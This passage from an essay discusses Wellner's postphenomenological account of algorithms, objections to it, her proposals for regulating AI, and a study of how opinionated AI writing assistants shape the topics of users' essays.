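Two objections to postphenomenology date from 2015, before Wellner's first chapter on algorithms. According to Wellner, Bantwal Rao and colleagues argued that analyzing relations between people and technologies misses relations of power, and Diane Michelfelder argued that postphenomenology looks mainly at users' experience and should pay more attention to the developers who shape a technology. Both objections also apply to the formulas for AI. For example, when Facebook's software selects who will see a job advertisement, the formula for maximum opacity includes a user, an algorithm and a dataset, but not the company that built the system and earns money from it.

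Wellner accepted in 2024 that describing human-technology relations was not enough, and drew on two colleagues to add ethics and politics. Verbeek argued in *Moralizing Technology* (2011) that technologies can't be neutral because they affect people's moral experience and judgement. Rosenberger's *Callous Objects* (2017) examined street benches designed to keep homeless people away. A bench can serve as a seat or a bed, so a city that chooses benches nobody can lie on has made a political decision about who may use the street. Rosenberger later wrote that injustice can come from a technology's design, from how communities install it, or from how people use it, which brings designers and policymakers into the analysis.

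Wellner also saw a limit to the comparison with benches. Someone who tries to sleep on such a bench discovers the problem at once, but a job applicant rejected by a program can't tell whether gender or race played a part. Wellner turned to regulators because people can hardly contest a decision that they don't know was unfair.

### Advice to regulators

Wellner, who studied law before philosophy, has been the academic manager of an Israeli government community on AI regulation since 2022, according to her CV. Her proposal responds to a weakness she sees in the European Union's AI Act. The Act ranks applications of AI by the harm they could do, and any list of applications can go out of date. The first draft appeared in April 2021, ChatGPT then became popular, and legislators negotiated changes until December 2023.

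Wellner would instead have regulators start from her four algorithmic relations. For each relation, they would ask three questions, which she adapts from Verbeek's later work on politics: in what space does it take place, what can people do there, and what is at stake? Under such rules, regulators would treat real-time face recognition of people at a demonstration differently from that of shoppers, rather than putting all of it in one forbidden category. If someone invented a way to identify people by their genes from a distance, the same rules could cover it without a new law.

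The questions also lead to other duties. Chatbot operators would have to disclose the context and purpose of a conversation, as well as that the user is talking to a bot. During elections, everyone should be able to see and respond to political advertisements, including people outside the target group.

Wellner wants developers to disclose a system's operating logic while keeping their trade secrets. She wants regulation first to reveal relegation to users and then to give them ways to "regain their intentionality". If a system still imposes delegation on people, she argues, they should receive compensation for financial losses or damage to their human rights.

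This answers the objection about power better than the formulas do, because it names companies, political parties and regulators who would have to act. It also weakens Wellner's claim that users cannot resist. If regulation can give users back some control, their helplessness comes from how companies currently run these systems, not from AI itself.

The opacity of machine learning limits what disclosure can achieve. If even the developers can't explain why a program rejected one CV, the applicant will have trouble proving a claim for compensation. Flexible rules are also open to dispute. A company can look up whether its product is on a list, but it could argue for years about which relation the product creates, especially since one system can create several.

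### One "I" or many

Another objection concerns the shape of the formulas, which run in a line from one human to the world. In *The Hermeneutic Circle of Data Visualization*, Dario Rodighiero and Alberto Romele argue that this line leaves out "iterativity", meaning that people use a technology repeatedly and change with it, and "collectivity", meaning that they often do so together. Rodighiero is a designer, and Romele is a philosopher who co-edited the volume containing Wellner's 2018 chapter.

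Rodighiero and Romele's example is the Affinity Map, a picture of collaboration among about a thousand scholars at one school of the Swiss university EPFL. It shows laboratories as large nodes with their members inside, connected by joint teaching, supervision and publications. In 2016 the school displayed the map as a 250-square-metre floor covering. Scholars looked down at it from balconies, then walked across it to find their laboratory and then themselves. Some found that the mark for their publications was empty, usually because of faulty metadata. Scholars could change how they appeared on the map by uploading their papers, so its readers were also partly its authors. The designers revised the map in response to comments and showed it again the next year. Rodighiero and Romele suggest replacing Ihde's straight arrow with a circular one, written human ↻ (technology–world).

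They direct the objection at postphenomenology in general, but grant that it does not rule out circular processes. They list Wellner's writing relations, written as human ← algorithm → text → world, among the recent variations on Ihde's scheme. The algorithm writes a text and suggests to the human what to read. In this version, the arrow pointing at the human means that the algorithm shapes what people perceive, not that it interprets them.

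Wellner's examples already include repetition, since Smart Compose and the border gate both feed data back into the system. Collective use is harder to fit into her formulas. Other users' searches may have influenced the results of the Facebook search for photos of male friends, but those users appear only as data. Political advertising raises the same problem. A targeted advertisement can help decide an election that affects people who never saw it, and a description of their own experience would not reveal its influence.

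In the 2024 article, Wellner concedes that postphenomenologists may have to expand the experiencing "I" to a "we". She adds that a "we" is more than a collection of "I"s because it involves different mechanisms, but she leaves these for later work, so the article does not answer the objection. In September 2025 she and Richard Lewis organised panels called "Rethinking the 'I' in Postphenomenology" at the annual meeting of the Society for Social Studies of Science, where she also gave a talk on the subject.

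### Pens, typewriters and language models

Wellner's article on regulation is one of seven papers in a collection on postphenomenology and AI in the *Journal of Human-Technology Relations*. In the editorial, Mykhailov calls the article "pioneering" for applying postphenomenology to regulation. He has written with Wellner, who is also an associate editor of the journal, so his assessment is not fully independent.

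Several of the other papers concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. As Mykhailov summarises them, Soraj Hongladarom and Auriane van der Vaeren regard these models as new "hermeneutic agents" that interpret texts, whereas Wellner claims that algorithms interpret their users. Stefania Matei comes closer to combining Wellner's two claims, because she describes models that adapt their account of the past to a user's preferences and earlier conversations. Selin Gerlek and Sebastian Weydner-Volkmann study ChatGPT's interface and argue that people bring greetings and politeness to it from human conversation. Mykhailov thinks the school still lacks a systematic approach to AI, though Wellner's four formulas are one attempt to provide it.

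The collection also includes *The Writer In-between*, in which Yaghoobian (2025) argues that writers and their tools have always shaped each other, so the change may be smaller than Wellner's formulas suggest. Friedrich Nietzsche took up the typewriter when his sight was failing, and observed that writing tools also work on our thoughts. A century later, Jacques Derrida felt that his Mac contained an "internal demon" whose workings he couldn't understand. Even a pen affects the process of writing, since it sometimes fails to write.

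Yaghoobian takes from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari the idea that analysis should start between the writer and the tool. On this view, the two form a whole that does the writing and changes both of them.

Yaghoobian does not discuss Wellner, but their accounts conflict in at least two places. In Wellner's formulas, intentionality has a direction, which AI reverses, whereas Yaghoobian holds that writers and their tools always influence each other. Wellner also says that relegation downgrades human intentionality, but Yaghoobian welcomes a less human-centred view and suggests that working with a language model can be a source of creativity. He cites writers who tried an AI writing assistant, including Ken Liu, who wanted to be steered in unfamiliar directions and built on its suggestions for that purpose.

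The conflict with Wellner's account is smaller than it first appears, because Yaghoobian grants that language models differ from older tools. A pen connects a writer with ink and paper, while a language model connects the writer with data sources, developers, other users and other AI systems. The model can widen or narrow the range of what a writer comes up with. His argument also does not count against the claim that algorithms interpret users, since a pen collects no information about the person holding it.

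### Writing in response to suggestions

Whether a program that proposes sentences affects writers differently from a plain text editor is partly an empirical question. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Reactive Writers*. They asked 19 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to write a short opinion on whether social media is good for society. An assistant based on GPT-3, an early large language model, offered to continue the text whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. The researchers had instructed it to favour either a positive or a critical view. Immediately after each session, they replayed it to the writer, pausing at particular moments to ask what the writer had been thinking.

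They also analysed records of 1,291 sessions from an earlier, similar experiment. People wrote without AI in 462 sessions, with a positive assistant in 423 and with a critical one in 406. The researchers used language models to help sort the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as loneliness or access to news.

Bhat and colleagues used the interviews to describe "reactive writing" in three stages. First, a suggestion captures the writer's attention, often before the writer has worked out what to say. One participant, a trained writer, complained, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Next, the writer decides whether to keep the suggestion, usually by asking whether it is acceptable. Agreeing with a finished sentence takes less effort than composing one, and many participants also admired the assistant's prose. Finally, the writer adapts the suggestion,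 for example by adding a personal experience. Writers thus judged suggestions instead of forming ideas, and used their own experience to support points the assistant had raised.

The session records fit this description. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average, but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. They had suggestions on screen for 109 to 112 seconds. The researchers calculated that people writing without AI paused long enough for suggestions to have been on screen for only 72 seconds, and inferred that people with the assistant spent at least 37 seconds evaluating the suggestions.

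Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic was also associated with about four times the odds that the topic appeared in the writer's essay. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when the researchers counted only words the writers had typed themselves. Part of this association may exist because the assistant continued texts that people had already started, so their topics influenced its suggestions. But that would not easily explain why people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the positive one wrote more about global connections. People without AI covered a wider range of topics than either group.

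Participants still felt in control, because they could reject a suggestion or change it later. One said he had not been influenced, since he had chosen not to use some of the suggestions. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical points about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Nobody forced these writers to accept a sentence, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant suggested.

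Bhat and colleagues' study supports Wellner's claim that algorithms shape what users perceive, though they did not design it to test her account. It also fits her idea that the user's role changes when an algorithm does some of the writing, since people who sat down to write spent much of their time reading. They remained active, judging, editing and expanding the text.

Wellner's statement that users cannot resist fits the participants' behavior less well. One participant typed quickly so that no suggestion would appear, and others rejected suggestions or argued against them. But those who argued against a suggestion were still writing about a topic the assistant had introduced.

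The study does not test the claim that algorithms interpret users, because the assistant responded to the words on the page and its opinion came from the researchers, not from inferences about the writer. The study also illustrates the objection about developers, since Wellner's formula leaves out the researchers who gave the assistant its opinion.

As for Yaghoobian's argument, the people without AI also used a writing tool, an online text editor. An editor may influence how people write, but it does not suggest loneliness as a topic. Still, Bhat and colleagues call their work "not strictly causal" and warn that an assistant that is less opinionated or interrupts less often may have weaker effects.

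### Attention and imagination

Wellner gives users a more active role in *Artificial Intelligence and the Need to Redefine Human Traits* (2024), where she reconsiders two human capacities. The first is attention. She prefers to speak of "multi-attentions" rather than use the common image of a searchlight that falls on one object at a time. Someone crossing a busy street can watch the cars, look out for holes in the road and think about family matters at the same time, giving each a different degree of attention. Wellner has used this idea to defend talking on a cell phone while driving, which Rosenberger considers dangerous.

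Wellner's account implies that a writer can keep thinking while a suggestion is on the screen, but several participants in the writing study said that suggestions stopped them from thinking. Reading one sentence while composing another may be harder than combining some other activities, because both involve language. Wellner could reply that the participants' attention to their own ideas weakened but did not disappear. However, we cannot tell from her concept when one activity will leave too little attention for another.

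The second capacity is imagination, which Wellner describes as made of layers, some governed by the technology and some by the "I". For example, Google's Deep Dream Generator alters a picture in several rounds until it looks like a hallucination, while the user supplies the picture and gives meaning to the result. Wellner says users can also redirect what the technology produces by adding or recombining layers. This is her answer to how people can resist AI's intentionality and "reverse the arrow".

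Similarly, one participant in the writing study accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people, then explained how it did so from his own experience. But adding a layer does not always change the direction. Another participant reworded suggestions because using them directly felt like copying, and described the result as "the same ideas, but just written differently."

Writers may find it easier to redirect a program if they have their own idea before they see its suggestion. Bhat and colleagues recommend that designers show suggestions at the cursor only when the writer's direction is already clear. Suggestions that could change the topic or the writer's position could appear less often, in a sidebar, for writers to consult when they choose. This would be one practical way to help users regain their intentionality, as Wellner asks regulators to do.
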